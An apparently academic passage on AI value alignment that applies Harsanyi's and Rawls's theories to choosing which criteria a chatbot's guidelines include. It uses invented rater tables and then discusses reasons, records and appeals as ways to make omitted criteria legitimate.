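Sometimes a list has room for one more criterion and two groups want different ones. The economist John Harsanyi and Rawls disagreed about how to settle such conflicts. Harsanyi proved a theorem that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues restate for AI. It assumes that the preferences of each person and of the AI system are consistent enough to represent as numbers, called utilities, and that people share the same beliefs about the facts. If the system must also prefer whatever everyone prefers, its utility for an outcome x has to be a weighted sum of theirs:

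U(x) = w₁U₁(x) + w₂U₂(x) + ... + wₙUₙ(x)

Harsanyi argued that everyone's utility should have equal weight. He reasoned that a risk-neutral person with an equal chance of being any member of society would choose the highest average utility. Rawls also imagined people choosing without knowing who they would be, behind a "veil of ignorance", but argued that they would give priority to the worst off.

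In the invented example below, each number is how well the chatbot serves a group, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Criterion added | Majority (88 raters) | Devout raters (12) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 50 | 76.4 |
| "Be concise" | 82 | 50 | 78.2 |
| "Draw on the user's faith if the user mentions it" | 80 | 60 | 77.6 |

Harsanyi's rule adds "be concise", because a small gain for each of 88 people adds up to more than a larger gain for each of 12. Rawls's priority for the worst off, applied to these scores, adds the criterion about faith.

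Unlike majority rule, Harsanyi's rule would choose the faith criterion if that raised the devout raters' score by more than about 14.7 points (2 × 88/12). A developer therefore has to know how much each group would gain, which ordinary comparisons do not measure. Dropping the criterion with the fewest votes follows Harsanyi's rule only if everyone's gains are about the same size. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that the rule can work even with better data, because people's preferences have gaps and there is no agreed way to compare utilities between people.

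Rawls's view does not automatically favour the devout raters either. Both Gowaikar and colleagues' work and the training method that favours the worst-off group connect it to the rater with the highest error. But Rawls was concerned with people's position in society, so a rich believer who receives poor consolation is hardly among the worst off. Gabriel considers a strong version of this view, under which AI counts as aligned only if it benefits the world's poorest people. A developer who accepted this might put health advice for those people ahead of a criterion about religious comfort.

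### What makes an omission legitimate

People are more likely to accept losing if they can see why they lost. Caputo compares AI models to judges, who give reasons that guide later decisions. A developer could similarly give a reason for every criterion it leaves out, though some reasons would be much better than others. The table applies this to criteria from the earlier examples.

| Omitted criterion | Reason given | Does the reason justify the omission? |
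|---|---|---|
| "Help employers avoid hiring women" | It harms applicants | Yes, however many raters want it |
| "Draw on the user's faith" | It applies to only 3% of comparisons | Not by itself, because a rare criterion can matter a great deal to someone |
| "Give firm moral guidance" | Most raters chose against it | Perhaps as a default, but not for users who ask for such guidance |
| "Decline at first if a friend offers to pay" | It conflicts with the usual meaning of "respectful" | No, because the reason only restates the majority's custom |

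The developer should also keep a record of the criteria it dropped, as CoVal does by publishing a full list alongside each short one. This would take little extra work for Inverse Constitutional AI, which already counts each criterion's votes. Recording whose preferences were left out would be harder because, as Gowaikar and colleagues note, several well-known datasets, including WebGPT and ImageReward, do not show which rater made which judgment. Where that information exists, publishing it could expose members of a small group, so a public record might describe the dropped criteria without identifying the raters who favored them.

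A record is of little use if nobody can challenge it. Kazeev and Phan recommend publishing each version of their floor with its reasons, and letting affected communities, researchers and regulators challenge it. This works only if someone has the power to change the list, preferably someone other than the staff who wrote it. Gabriel adds that people should still endorse the principles after seeing them in practice. For example, the Americans who voted for the "least scary" response might have changed their minds after a chatbot refused to write a horror story.

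As Kazeev and Phan argue, the legitimacy of a process is distinct from the quality of the norms it produces. Giving reasons, keeping a record and allowing appeals may be enough to justify leaving out a preference, or even a value when space is short, but they are not enough to justify leaving out a claim. If a developer published its reasons, heard the devout raters' appeal and still let its chatbot mock grieving believers, it would have wronged them despite following a fair procedure.
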